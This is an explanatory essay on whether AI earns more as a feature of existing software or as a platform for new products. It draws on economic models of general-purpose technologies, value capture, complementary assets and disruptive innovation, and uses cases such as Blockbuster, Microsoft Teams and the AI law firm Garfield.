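# AI as a feature or as a platform: the lesson drawn from internet history, and who profits from AI

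## What features, platforms and layers are

Companies generally sell artificial intelligence either by adding it to a product that people already use or by building a new product around it. Economists, investors and the companies themselves disagree about which approach pays better. They also disagree about which of the many suppliers behind every AI product, from power stations to software firms, will make the money. Arguments on both questions rely heavily on history. Many writers class AI with electricity and the internet as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads across many industries, keeps improving and makes invention in those industries more productive. They look to the earlier technologies for clues about who profits.

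### Features, products and applications

A word processor might add a button marked "summarise". When the user presses it, the program sends the open document to a language model (software that has learned from a large body of writing to produce text of its own) and displays a summary. People still buy the word processor to write documents, and most of them would keep it if the button vanished. Microsoft and Google both sell assistants of roughly this kind, Copilot inside Microsoft 365 and Gemini inside Google Workspace. The Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur point out in *Up the Stack* that a customer who already pays for the surrounding software sees the AI as costing nothing extra.

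The same model could power a very different product. Garfield is a law firm in England that recovers unpaid debts of up to £10,000. A client uploads invoices and contracts to its website, and the AI drafts the documents, handles the correspondence and guides the client through the claim. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm* describes the case of a freelance HR consultant whose client owed her £7,000. Garfield generated the formal letter that precedes a lawsuit, prepared and issued the claim, responded to the defence and counterclaim, drafted four witness statements and assembled the trial papers. A human barrister argued the case in court, and the consultant won.

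People still oversee the process. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which authorised Garfield in May 2025, requires named solicitors to answer for everything the system produces. The system needs the client's approval for each step, and it cannot propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing cases. But the service only makes sense with a model at its centre. Garfield's founder says small businesses often let such debts go because chasing them takes too much time and money. By mid-2026 clients had started more than 600 claims, and the firm had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 in a little over a year. That is under £1,000 for each claim started, though some will still be running, and few people would hire a solicitor by the hour for sums like that.

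The summarise button is an AI feature, meaning an AI function added to a product whose purpose and design don't change. A product is what the customer chooses and pays for. Garfield is an application, which in AI usually means a product that uses a model to do a particular job for an end customer.

People can disagree about whether something is a feature or a product. When Steve Jobs of Apple met the founders of Dropbox, which stores people's files online, he told them that they had "a feature, not a product", according to a magazine profile that Longreads excerpted. He meant that file storage belonged inside something larger, and Apple soon announced its own version, iCloud. Meanwhile, customers were choosing Dropbox as a separate product. An AI company can face the same problem if a large software firm can copy its whole product as a feature of the firm's own software, because customers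 may stop seeing a reason to pay for it separately.

### Three things called platforms

A platform, in the broadest sense, is something other people build products on. The word covers at least three arrangements, which differ greatly in who gets paid.

The internet's protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, are a platform without an owner. Carpenter (1996) wrote in *Architectural Principles of the Internet*, a memo for the engineers' body that oversees the network's design, that "nobody owns the Internet". The central protocol works over any kind of cable or radio link, so it can serve as one platform for many kinds of services. The network only carries packets of data and leaves nearly everything else to the machines at its edges. Someone who wanted to open a web shop therefore needed no permission from the protocol's designers and owed them no fee. AI has a few similar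 standards, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools and data. Its developer, Anthropic, contributed it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a neutral body that the Linux Foundation set up.

Windows is a platform with an owner. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* (1999), from the American government's antitrust case against Microsoft, explained how an operating system becomes a platform. It provides application programming interfaces (APIs), through which outside developers' programs can use ready-made blocks of code, for instance to display text on the screen. A program written for one system's APIs generally won't run on another until someone adapts it. Developers therefore depend on the platform's owner, and so do users, who want the programs. The court concluded that a single firm that controlled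 all licences for operating systems of this type could charge well above the competitive price for a long time without losing so many customers that the higher price became unprofitable.

A marketplace is a platform in another sense, because it connects two groups who need each other, such as shoppers and shops, or players and makers of video games. In *Ohio v. Am. Express* (2018), the US Supreme Court treated a credit-card network as a "two-sided platform". Cardholders get credit and rewards, merchants get quick, guaranteed payment, and neither group has much use for the network without the other.

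Economists use a sharper definition, because under a loose one every shop would count as a marketplace. *Two-Sided Markets* (Rochet and Tirole, 2005) calls a market two-sided if the number of transactions changes when a platform shifts some of its transaction fee from buyers to sellers, or the reverse, while keeping the total the same. A sales tax fails this test because the price adjusts, so it makes no difference whether the shop or the shopper pays. Payment cards usually pass it, because a merchant cannot easily add the card fee only to the bills of customers who pay by card. This is why a platform may charge one group little or nothing and earn its money from the other.

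One product can be a platform in more than one of these senses. Apple owns the iPhone's operating system and decides what may run on it. It also runs the App Store, which brings developers and users together. The store offered 1.4 million apps by January 2015, according to *Pipelines Platforms and the New Rules of Strategy* (2017). More users attracted more developers and vice versa, which economists call a network effect.

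AI models do not fit neatly into any one of the three. A company that builds on OpenAI's models through an API is much like a developer writing for Windows, since OpenAI owns the model and sets the price. An open-weight model is closer to the internet's protocols. Its developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer cannot later raise the price of copies already in circulation. OpenAI also opened a marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT, but Narayanan and Kapur consider it unsuccessful. The claim that AI is a platform therefore leaves open whether an owner will collect a fee from the companies that build on it, as with Windows, or whether many companies may prosper without paying one, as with the internet's protocols.

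### The layers of AI

The summarise button and Garfield both rely on the same sort of supply chain, which people in the industry describe as a stack of layers. A layer is one stage in the supply of AI. The table lists one company for each layer, though most layers have many more.

| Layer | Example | What it sells | Who buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and data centres | Constellation Energy | Electricity, much of it from nuclear plants | Utilities, businesses and technology companies with data centres |
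| Chips | Nvidia | Processors that do very many calculations at once | Cloud companies, server makers, model developers |
| Rented computing | Amazon | Time on the machines in its data centres | Model developers, application companies, other businesses |
| Models | Anthropic | Use of its Claude models | Application companies, other businesses, individuals |
| Applications | Garfield | Recovery of small debts | Small businesses, freelancers, law firms |
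| Firms that use AI | PwC | Audits and business advice | Its own clients |

Money moves up this table as each company pays its suppliers. A client pays an application company, which pays a model developer, usually by the token, a unit of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The model developer needs computing power to train its models and to run them afterwards, which is called inference, and it often rents that power from a cloud company. The cloud company buys chips and electricity. There are also supply chains within layers. For example, Nvidia designs its processors, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them on machines bought from ASML in the Netherlands.

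There is no official list of layers, and published lists differ. Jensen Huang (2026), who runs Nvidia, counts five in *AI Is a 5-Layer Cake*, namely energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He regards energy as the limit on how much AI the world can produce. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements bulletin *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, also count five, but they begin with chips and give a separate layer to training data and the tools for handling it.

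Neither list includes firms that only use AI. A companion study, *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026), excluded such firms on purpose. Rishabh and Shreeti used a language model to sort companies into AI producers, AI users and the rest, checked the results by hand, and kept 1,246 producers, each valued above $500 million. That is sensible for a map of the AI industry, but excluding users from a study of who gains from AI would leave out a possible winner. An accounting firm that uses AI to cut its costs may gain more than the company that sold it the software.

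Companies don't stay in one layer either. Frost and colleagues found that the large listed American AI firms operated on average in two of the study's five layers in the early 2000s, and now operate in three or four. Microsoft rents out computing and also sells the word processor with the AI in it. OpenAI sells the use of its models to application companies while competing with some of them through ChatGPT. It may therefore be hard to tell from a company's total profit which layer earned it.

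### Value created and value captured

In *Positive Sum Future* (2025), Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella recalls a test he attributes to Bill Gates, under which something is a platform when the economic value of everybody who uses it exceeds the value of the company that made it. The test compares two quantities that are easily confused: value creation, the total benefit a technology brings, and value capture, the part of that benefit a given firm keeps as profit.

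Suppose an AI tool saves a firm $100 in staff time and costs the seller $10 to supply. The tool creates $90 of value. If there is only one seller, any price between $10 and $100 leaves both sides better off. At $99 the seller makes $89 and the customer gains $1, while at $40 the seller makes $30 and the customer gains $60. The price depends on bargaining, but a lone seller with many small customers can usually hold out for a price near $100.

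Now two more sellers arrive with identical tools and costs. One charges $99, another offers $80 to win the customer, the third goes to $60, and the undercutting stops only near $10, where a further cut would mean selling at a loss. The tool still saves the customer $100, so it creates as much value as before, but the customer now keeps almost all of the $90 and the sellers make next to nothing.

Brandenburger and Stuart (1996), in *Value-based Business Strategy*, generalized this reasoning. A firm's "added value" is the total value created with the firm in the market, minus the total that the others could create without it. Under certain conditions, no firm can capture more than its added value. The lone seller's added value is $90, because without it there is no tool. Each of the three identical sellers has an added value of zero, because if one closed, the customer would buy from another.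 To earn anything, a seller has to differ from its rivals. If one of the three improves its tool so that it saves $120, it can charge up to $30, because the customer still gains $90, the same as from paying a rival $10 to save $100. The improved seller's profit is at most $20, even though its tool creates $110 of value.

The $10 in the example is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. It excludes what the sellers spent developing the tool, so if each of them spent $50 million, a price of $10 recovers none of it. The three tools are also a commodity, a good that buyers treat as the same whoever sells it, so sellers can compete only on price. In real markets, prices seldom fall this far. The price stays higher if the sellers cannot serve everyone who wants the tool, or if they avoid undercutting one another.

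Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supply. The lone seller charging $99 has a gross margin of about 90%, the seller of the improved tool at $30 has 67%, and the three identical sellers at $10 have none. Narayanan and Kapur put the gross margin of business software at 75% or more over several decades. A high gross margin does not guarantee a profit, because it still has to cover research, marketing and administration.

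Switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or data by changing supplier. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that a PC owner leaving Windows for a system such as Apple's needed a new operating system, computer, accessories and programs, and had to learn to use them and replace old files. In the example of the three identical sellers, if switching involves $25 worth of trouble for a customer, the current supplier can charge almost $35 before the customer has a reason to leave.

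Complements are goods used together, so each is worth more when the other is cheaper or better. Razors and blades are the usual example, and in AI, applications are complements to models. Chips and energy, further down the stack, are complements too. Huang writes that when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong open-weight model, free of charge, more people built applications, and demand rose for the chips and energy needed to run them. Free models benefit Huang because he sells chips. They also benefit Garfield, since a price war among model developers would cut its costs. Whether Garfield kept the saving or had to pass it on to its clients would depend on how many other firms were offering to chase the same debts.

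## The argument that AI is something to build on

Huang's point about DeepSeek was that a free model raised demand for chips because other people made things with it. Many writers take the idea much further. They argue that an AI model is worth little until somebody builds on it, and that companies which merely add AI to their existing products are repeating a mistake that established firms made with the internet. Few of them lay the argument out step by step. At its strongest, it needs five premises:

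1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. Most of the value of such a technology comes from new products and new ways of working that people invent to take advantage of it. Doing the old jobs a little faster brings much less.
3. An AI feature leaves a product's purpose and design as they were, so it can bring only the smaller gain.
4. Several developers sell models of similar quality, so competition will stop them from charging for most of the value that other people create with those models.
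5. Companies that design products around AI can keep a good part of that value, because rivals cannot easily copy them.

If all five premises hold, the largest profits will go to companies that treat AI as something to build on, and AI features will disappoint. But the premises about how value arises could be true even if those about who keeps it are false, and supporters of the argument rarely defend both sets.

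### Blockbuster's website

*AI is not a feature*, published in the newsletter of the spreadsheet company Equals when GPT-4 was a leading model, gives one popular version of the argument. It opens with Blockbuster, the American chain of video rental shops. In October 1996 Blockbuster promised a website that would be "online at full speed with a hot and happening Entertainment Central". According to Equals, the site that went up a month later showed the top releases available in the shops. Less than a year after that, Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, which let people order DVDs on the web and sent them by post. Blockbuster took seven years to launch a rival service.

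Equals sees the same mistake in the sparkle emoji, the icon many software companies put on their AI buttons. The comparison draws on the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who distinguished sustaining innovations, which improve existing products, from disruptive ones, which bring new capabilities that customers undervalue at first, often in products that are cheaper and worse overall. Blockbuster treated the web as a sustaining innovation. Equals wants software companies to treat AI as a "new substrate", a material for making features. It praises the email program Superhuman for putting a one-sentence summary of each conversation under the subject line without waiting for the user to ask.

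The examples don't fit the title well. People still use Superhuman to read and send email, so its summary is an AI feature, though a good one. Equals improved its own program by merging a special keyboard shortcut for AI into the ordinary command menu. That is useful advice about designing features, but it gives no reason not to build them. One reader also objected to the use of Christensen's theory, in which a sustaining innovation improves what the most profitable customers already value, while a disruptive one appeals to poorer customers for new reasons. A brilliant AI function in an expensive program would then be sustaining, and a stripped-down program with AI to help people set it up might be disruptive.

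The Blockbuster story is also more complicated than the essay suggests. The dates are about right. Fortune (2024) puts Netflix's founding in 1997, and Commoncog's *How Blockbuster Nearly Killed Netflix* puts the start of Blockbuster Online around mid-2004. But Blockbuster began studying the business well before then. In 2002 it paid $1 million for an online DVD rental company with 10,000 subscribers, and two of its managers spent a year comparing the new subscribers with customers in the shops. They found early on that people who rented online also liked to rent in person.

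For two and a half years, Netflix signed up about 70% of new online subscribers and Blockbuster about 30%. Then, in two months around the end of 2006, those percentages reversed. Hastings later told the architect of Blockbuster's service, "You had us in checkmate." John Antioco, who ran Blockbuster at the time, confirmed in Next TV's *Blockbuster's Famous 2002 Netflix Rebuff?* that the two companies held serious merger talks in early 2007. The sign-ups don't show that Blockbuster's service was profitable, and the company may have been paying too much for them. Still, an established company had added an online service to its shops and, for a while, signed up more new online subscribers than the company that started online.

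People who were there disagree about why Blockbuster then failed. Antioco had fallen out with the investor Carl Icahn, and James Keyes was chief executive by the end of 2007. In a passage quoted in Korn Ferry's *How Blockbuster Became ‘House of Cards’*, Antioco claims that the company "essentially abandoned" its online strategy. In *Icahn, Antioco Opine on Blockbuster Fall*, Gruenwedel (2011) summarised essays by Antioco and Icahn that blamed boardroom infighting, and called the essays self-serving. Keyes told Retail Dive that Blockbuster might have survived if its debts had not come due during a financial crisis.

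Blockbuster's debt can be traced to 2004, when the media company Viacom spun it off and Blockbuster paid its shareholders a dividend of about $905 million. Next TV's *Viacom Blockbuster Split Up* reports that Viacom's share was $738 million. S&P Global Ratings' *Research Update* (2004) shows that Blockbuster planned to use $1.45 billion of new credit to fund the dividend and replace older loans. At the end of 2009 it still owed $856 million, and its revenue had dropped 23% to $4.1 billion, according to Chopra and Veeraiyan's *Movie Rental Business* (2017). It filed for bankruptcy the next year.

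Retail Dive notes that Blockbuster also competed with Walmart and other big shops, which sold films for as little as $5 when Blockbuster charged about $4 to rent a new one, and that late fees, which customers hated, had once supplied more than 15% of its revenue. Netflix certainly took customers from Blockbuster, but Blockbuster's fall is poor evidence that a bad website, or even a late start on the web, doomed it.

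### Business AI and the internet of 1991

Fast Company Middle East's *Enterprise AI is in 1991. Where's its web?* bases the argument on a different piece of history. In 1991, universities and laboratories already used the internet to send email, move files and operate distant computers. An ordinary company could do little with it until Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web added page addresses, a common page format and browsers. The columnist compares language models to the internet's protocols before the web. A firm that wants to use a model in its operations today is like a bookshop trying to sell online in 1991, which would have had to build every part of the system itself.

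According to the columnist, a company needs an AI system that remembers earlier work, understands its customers and rules, tracks which tasks are waiting on others, and respects limits on who may do what. The system should also learn from results, connect to the company's other software, and work at the next company without a team of engineers rebuilding it. A model on its own supplies little of this, which would explain why so many corporate AI projects remain pilots or depend on consultants. The columnist expects whoever builds the missing layer to have more influence over the next phase than the companies with the largest models.

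The comparison fits work inside companies much better than it fits AI in general. In 1991, few people outside research institutions had any use for the internet. By May 2026, OpenAI was reporting more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, a figure the technology analyst Benedict Evans cites in a slide presentation. Only about 5% of those users paid. People can therefore use a model without waiting for the equivalent of the web. It is still unclear whether they can do so for complicated work that involves many people and a company's own records.

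### Evans's provisional thesis

In the same presentation, *AI eats the world*, Evans (2026) gave a more cautious version of the argument, which he called "a provisional thesis". He thinks chat is a terrible way to use most software, so general use will need applications, and the AI labs cannot build all of them. He also argues that models are commodities, without the network effects that helped Apple's App Store grow. He therefore expects models to become infrastructure and innovation to happen in the products built on them. He added that these answers might be wrong.

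Evans developed the thesis two months later. *Ways to think about token pricing* describes two extremes. In one, two or three giant models run half of everything and can charge what they like. In the other, models are like databases, which exist in enormous numbers and are used mainly to build other software. He expects something closer to databases once the current shortage of computing eases. He argues that model developers will do better only if something changes, such as rivals dropping out, network effects appearing, chatbots becoming complete products that need no other software around them, or governments restricting open-weight models.

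Evans draws on history, including that of the mobile networks, which carried vastly more data every year while other companies captured the value. But he warns that such comparisons cannot predict anything, and this applies equally to the comparisons with Blockbuster and 1991. He recalls that many clever people expected Google's Android to beat the iPhone because Android was "open" and the relatively open Windows PC had beaten Apple's Mac.

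Evans's thesis also omits a claim that Equals's argument depends on. He says that value will lie in software built on models, but Microsoft or any other company with an existing product could build that software. His slides describe firms first using a new technology to do old things better, and only later inventing things that were impossible before. Someone could accept the whole provisional thesis and still expect AI features to make a great deal of money.

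### Why each side waits for the other

Economics gives firmer support than stories about video shops to the claim that a technology depends on other people's inventions. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) named such technologies and modelled them formally. They spread widely because they perform a basic function that many industries need, as the steam engine and the electric motor did by supplying rotary motion. The definition requires wide use, steady improvement and what the paper calls innovational complementarities: advances in the technology make it more profitable for its users to innovate, and advances by users make it more profitable to improve the technology. Transistors went first into hearing aids, then into radios, televisions and computers, and each new use gave chip makers more reason to improve them.

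The model has one supplier of the technology and many "application sectors", the industries that buy it. The supplier chooses the technology's quality, z, and sells it at a price w, with a marginal cost of c. Each application sector chooses the technical level of its own products, T, and spends Cᵃ(T) on research to reach it. If πᵃ is the sector's payoff before that expense, it picks the T that maximises

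πᵃ(w, z, T) − Cᵃ(T).

The complementarity is an assumption about πᵃ:

∂²πᵃ / ∂z∂T > 0.

In words, one more step in T is worth more when z is higher. A software company that would not bother to rewrite its product for a weak AI model might do so for a strong one. The supplier, meanwhile, maximises

(w − c)X − Cᵍ(z),

where X is the total quantity that the application sectors buy and Cᵍ(z) is the cost of the supplier's own research. Better applications increase X, so they make it worthwhile to raise z. A better or cheaper technology also attracts sectors that had no use for it before.

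Each side's investment encourages the other's, but each side pays the whole cost of its own research and receives only part of the benefit. An example much simpler than the original economic model shows the problem. Suppose a model developer could spend $50 million on a better model, and a software company could spend the same amount redesigning its product to suit that model.

| Who invests | Extra value created | Cost | Net gain |
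|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer only | $30 million | $50 million | −$20 million |
| Software company only | $30 million | $50 million | −$20 million |
| Both | $120 million | $100 million | $20 million |

Together the companies would gain $20 million if both invested. Suppose the price of the model splits any extra value equally between them. If both invest, the developer receives $60 million and spends $50 million, a gain of $10 million. But if only the software company invests, the developer receives half of $30 million, or $15 million, and spends nothing, so it would rather wait. The software company faces the same figures and would also rather wait, so neither invests.

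Changing the split doesn't help. Once the software company has invested, an investment by the developer raises the total from $30 million to $120 million. The developer needs at least $50 million of the extra $90 million, or about 56%, to cover its cost. The software company also needs about 56%, and the two shares add up to more than 100%.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg proved a more general result. When companies can choose how much to invest, they do not necessarily refuse to invest, but they invest too little if they deal with one another only through ordinary sales. The technology and its applications are then worse than would be best for everyone together, and the same number of industries or fewer use the technology. The proof assumes that an improvement in the technology is worth at least as much to everyone together as to the supplier. They consider this more plausible than the reverse,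 and note that the result may hold even without it, but they could not work out in which cases.

They show that the problem does not depend on monopoly pricing. If the supplier charges only its marginal cost, users have the right incentive to innovate, but the supplier cannot recover its research spending. If it charges each customer everything the technology is worth to that customer, the supplier has the right incentive, but its users have none. A price in between leaves both with too little incentive. In the example, a binding contract could solve the problem, since the companies could promise to invest and take $10 million each, but in practice it's hard to write an enforceable promise to invent something.

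If a second software company, in another industry, had the same costs and benefits as the first, the developer would still need only one $50 million improvement but could collect from two customers. If it takes 40% of the extra value from each, all three companies can profit by investing, provided that each expects the others to do so. Each software company therefore benefits from the other's existence, even if they have nothing else in common. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg think large early buyers have sometimes encouraged this kind of investment. American military purchases supported early microelectronics, as did demand from IBM and from AT&T's telephone business, the Bell System.

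They describe the likely result of ordinary buying and selling as "too little, too late". The delay arises because the two sides take turns. A computer maker can start designing a machine before Intel finishes its next processor, but needs the actual chip to complete the work. Suppose each side needs 12 months to develop a new generation and cannot begin until the other has finished. A full round takes 24 months. If good information about the other's plans let each side do half its work in advance, a round would take 12. Poor information also makes companies more cautious, since they cannot count on improvements they cannot foresee.

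Bresnahan (2012), in *Generality, Recombination, and Reuse*, stresses that before a technology exists, the people who could use it may not know to ask for it. An inventor may understand the technology perfectly and have no idea what another industry would do with it. Putting an early version on sale lets people in that industry see it, experiment and come up with uses. This is perhaps the best argument for expecting important AI products that nobody can yet describe, and it is also a reason to be wary of anyone who claims to know what they will be.

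### Point, application and system solutions

In the model, every investment by a user adds a little to T. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, economists at the University of Toronto, look more closely at what users have to change. They see AI as a tool for prediction in the statistical sense of using available information to fill in missing information. Their book *Power and Prediction* (2022) distinguishes three ways of using AI, which Gans defined in an interview, IESE's *Artificial intelligence* (2023).

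A point solution improves an existing procedure without changing anything around it. An application solution makes a new procedure possible, but a firm can adopt it without changing its other operations. ("Application" here does not refer specifically to AI products.) A system solution requires changes in other, related activities. Goldfarb told the IET, the British engineering institution, that the best most firms can do with a machine in an old workflow is what they have always done, "but a little bit better".

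Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give a hospital example in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*. Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer trained an AI on data from 246,265 emergency visits to predict which patients were having heart attacks, and it did so better than the doctors. A hospital has two main tests. Cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries of the heart, costs about $28,000, gives a definite answer and allows immediate treatment. A stress test costs about $4,000 but is less accurate, and a patient who tests positive still needs catheterisation.

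A point solution would be to show doctors the AI's estimate and change nothing else. Doctors could then order the same number of tests, but for the patients who needed them more. An application solution might be to check the records of everyone sent home, every night, and have a nurse call back anyone at high risk. This would add a new procedure, but the emergency department could carry on as before.

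Better predictions may also make the stress test less useful, in which case the change would affect the whole system. Agrawal and colleagues use illustrative figures to estimate what each choice is worth to a doctor, who cares mostly about the patient's health, and to an administrator, who watches the hospital's profit.

| Choice | Doctor, 15% risk | Administrator, 15% risk | Doctor, 50% risk | Administrator, 50% risk |
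|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send patient home | $127,500 | $0 | $75,000 | $0 |
| Stress test first | $135,915 | $1,808 | $125,450 | $8,558 |
| Straight to catheter | $122,000 | $1,725 | $122,000 | $9,250 |

About 15% of the patients in the original data needed treatment. If that is all the doctor and the administrator know about a patient, they agree on a stress test. If the AI then sorts patients into those with almost no risk and those with a 50% risk, both agree to send the first group home, but they disagree about the second. The doctor still prefers a stress test, valuing it at $125,450 and the catheter at $122,000. The administrator would go straight to the catheter, valuing it at $9,250 and the stress test at $8,558.

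The administrator could withdraw the stress test, and doctors would then choose the catheter rather than send such patients home. But doctors may well object, and a regulator might take their side. To win them over, the hospital might have to change how it bills for tests or who is liable for unnecessary ones. It might even decide that the AI isn't worth the quarrel. A more accurate tool can go unused because it upsets an arrangement that used to suit everyone.

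Earlier technologies give some reason to take such costs seriously. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study of electronic medical records, which found that hospitals with few health-technology workers nearby still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adopting the records. Factories that replaced steam with electricity also faced a redesign problem. So a system solution can offer larger gains than a point solution and still be a bad investment for a particular organisation.

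### Whether the builders get paid

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model supports the idea that much of the value of a general-purpose technology depends on what its users invent, but it gives far less support to the idea that the companies doing the inventing will keep that value. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg partly assume that companies will keep it, because they define an application sector as one that can earn positive returns from its own research. They also allow for a perfectly competitive sector, where πᵃ measures the gain to consumers. All the benefit from better applications may then go to the people who buy them, as it did with the three identical sellers competing for one customer.

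Bresnahan acknowledges this gap in his later paper. Two inventions may be worth more together than apart, and each inventor receives some share of the additional value, but he writes that he is "agnostic" about how the shares are determined. They might depend on patents, bargaining power, or who came first, and the inventors together might collect less than the full additional value. Complementarity alone therefore doesn't show that AI application companies will become rich. A writer making that claim also has to explain why their share will be large.

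There is also confusion over who the users are. In the economists' model, an application sector is any industry that buys the technology and uses it to improve its own products or methods, so hospitals and banks count as well as companies that sell AI software. Banks wrote much of the early software for processing transactions on computers. In the heart-attack case, the hospital has to change its rules and its doctors have to accept them. An application company might sell the prediction tool for a modest fee while the hospital keeps most of the savings. That outcome would fit the claim that AI is something to build on, but it would disappoint investors in AI applications.

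Another weakness in the comparison with the internet is ownership. Nobody owns the internet's protocols, and Berners-Lee collected no fee from the shops that opened on the web. But the Fast Company column also compares AI's missing layer to SAP, whose software many companies use to run their finances and supply chains, and to Salesforce, which turned its sales software into a marketplace for other companies' programs. Both own their platforms and charge for them. If the missing layer resembles the web, thousands of companies may build freely on it and its inventor may earn little, but if it resembles Salesforce, its owner can keep part of what those companies earn. The column's prediction about who will hold power in AI depends on which model applies, and the analogy with 1991 cannot show which one does.

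Treating models as the equivalent of the internet's protocols relies on a similar unstated assumption, because the protocols are free to use, while OpenAI and Anthropic charge for their models. Open-weight models and competition may keep that price low, as Evans expects, but then the argument depends on them rather than on the comparison with protocols. A model developer could also build the missing layer itself and make money from both.

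Only the argument's claim about value creation holds up. If AI is a general-purpose technology, many of its largest benefits probably require new products and new ways of working, and some will arrive late because companies are waiting for one another. Adding AI to an old workflow will miss those benefits, but it can still be more profitable for the company that does it. In the example with the model developer and the software company, suppose the developer has already paid for the better model. If the software company adds the model to its existing product without a redesign, it creates $30 million of extra value and keeps $15 million. If it redesigns the product, it helps create $120 million and receives $60 million, but has only $10 million left after spending $50 million on the redesign.

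## The argument that AI pays best as a feature of existing products

The software company that earned more by adding AI to its old product than by redesigning it illustrates a broader argument. Established firms already have most of what they need to sell software. Their customers pay them every month, store years of documents with them and have already checked their security. A new company has to win all of that before many people will try its product. Supporters of this view therefore expect firms that had customers before AI arrived to get most of the money that AI brings to software makers.

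An established software company can start with far more customers than a new one. The venture investor Tunguz, in *When AI Favors the Incumbent*, puts Microsoft Office's customer base at more than a million companies and 350 million paid users. If one in fifty of those users used a new feature, it would have seven million users without Microsoft signing up anyone new.

A start-up can respond with a better product, but its customers will compare it with something they already have. TechFinitive's *AI-enabled SaaS vs moatless AI* asks what would stop a large firm from building a copy of a start-up's writing tool that is 25% worse and including it free in a software suite. Suppose the start-up's tool is worth $12 a month to a customer and the copy is worth $9. A customer who already has the copy will pay at most $3 a month for the original. If the start-up pays $2 a month per customer for the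 AI model it uses, it has $1 left for its other costs and any profit.

TechFinitive's example is Microsoft Teams, the workplace chat program that Microsoft included in its office suite to compete with Slack. According to Sacra's *Bundles Drive Collaboration Dominance*, Teams launched in 2017 and had 13 million daily users by July 2019, while Slack reported a little over 12 million about half a year later. A company that already paid for the suite could often switch Teams on. These user counts don't measure which program people preferred or how much Microsoft earned from Teams.

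### Why inventors lose to owners of complementary assets

In 1986 the economist David Teece tried to explain why firms that invent something often earn less from it than the firms that copy it. *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his paper, includes the example of the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. The scanner was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing, which EMI was badly placed to provide. General Electric, which already sold and serviced medical equipment, began taking orders for its own scanner in 1976 and led the market within a few years. EMI's scanner business collapsed in 1979, the same year its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and another company had to rescue EMI.

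Teece's explanation starts with how easily rivals can copy an invention. He calls protection "tight" if patents or secrecy keep imitators out, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and "loose" if they don't. To make and sell the product, an inventor also needs complementary assets, such as factories, distributors and repair staff. Some are generic, so anyone can buy or rent them, while others are specialised to the product and take a long time to build. When an invention is easy to copy and one firm controls a specialised asset that every seller needs, Teece thinks that firm could conceivably take all the profit. In Brandenburger and Stuart's terms, the firm's added value is large, while that of any single supplier of the invention is close to zero because many others could supply it.

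The IBM PC succeeded even though its technology was ordinary when it appeared in 1981. IBM had a trusted name and easy access to shops, and it published enough technical information for outsiders to make hardware and software for the machine. By mid-1983 they had produced at least 3,000 such products.

A summarise button has almost no protection against copying, since a competitor can see what it does and rent the same model. Rented computing is a generic asset. It is much harder to get permission to read a company's email and files, or a place in the program that its staff keep open all day. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, Teece (2018) classed AI as an "enabling technology", a junior version of a general-purpose technology, and wrote that pioneers of such technologies usually keep only a tiny fraction of the value. He thought firms using freely available AI software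 would need plenty of good data and a distinctive product.

He also expected narrowly focused algorithms to be the most promising way to make money, but general-purpose language models have since weakened that case. An established firm's data may now matter less for training a model than as material for the model to work on, since a model can summarise contracts only if it has access to them.

Timing complicates the argument. Teece held that complementary assets matter little until an industry settles on a dominant design, the form of product that most buyers come to expect. Before then, firms compete over what the product should be. If the best form of AI for office work is a panel beside the document, Microsoft is in a very strong position. If it is an agent that gathers the figures, writes the report and sends it without anyone opening a word processor, much of that position is worth less.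 People who disagree about whether AI features or new products will win are often disagreeing, without saying so, about which form AI will take.

### When new technology helps established firms

Equals used Christensen's theory to warn software companies about AI, but the theory also predicts when established firms will win. *What Is Disruptive Innovation?* (Christensen, Raynor and McDonald, 2015) stresses that an innovation can be a major breakthrough and still be sustaining, meaning that it makes a good product better for a firm's existing customers. In Christensen's study of disk-drive makers, only 6% of the newcomers that relied on sustaining innovations succeeded. *Foundations for Growth*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, explains that established firms have more resources and more to lose, so they fight hard for these markets. AI could therefore be a major breakthrough without hurting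 established software companies.

Whether AI pays best as a feature depends heavily on how a firm makes its money. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) point out in *Disruptive Innovation* that the internet was a sustaining innovation for catalogue retailers, who already took orders at a distance, and a disruptive one for shops. Much business software is priced per employee, or "seat". A model could help a firm that sells this way if it powers an assistant that makes each employee a little faster. The same model could hurt the firm if it powers an agent that lets a customer manage with half the staff, because the customer would then need half as many seats.

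Garfield, the debt-recovery firm, fits the disruptive pattern better. Christensen and his co-authors say that some disruptive products first sell to people who previously bought nothing, and many of Garfield's clients would probably not have pursued the money they were owed. Ordinary law firms had few such customers to lose.

Christensen, McDonald and colleagues say that established firms tend to "cram" a new technology into the markets they already serve. This can turn a disruptive innovation into a sustaining one, which is roughly what critics of AI features complain about. It can also go badly for the firm. In the 1950s RCA put transistors into products it had been making with vacuum tubes, while Sony used them in small radios for teenagers. As transistors improved, Sony moved into televisions and eventually disrupted firms like RCA.

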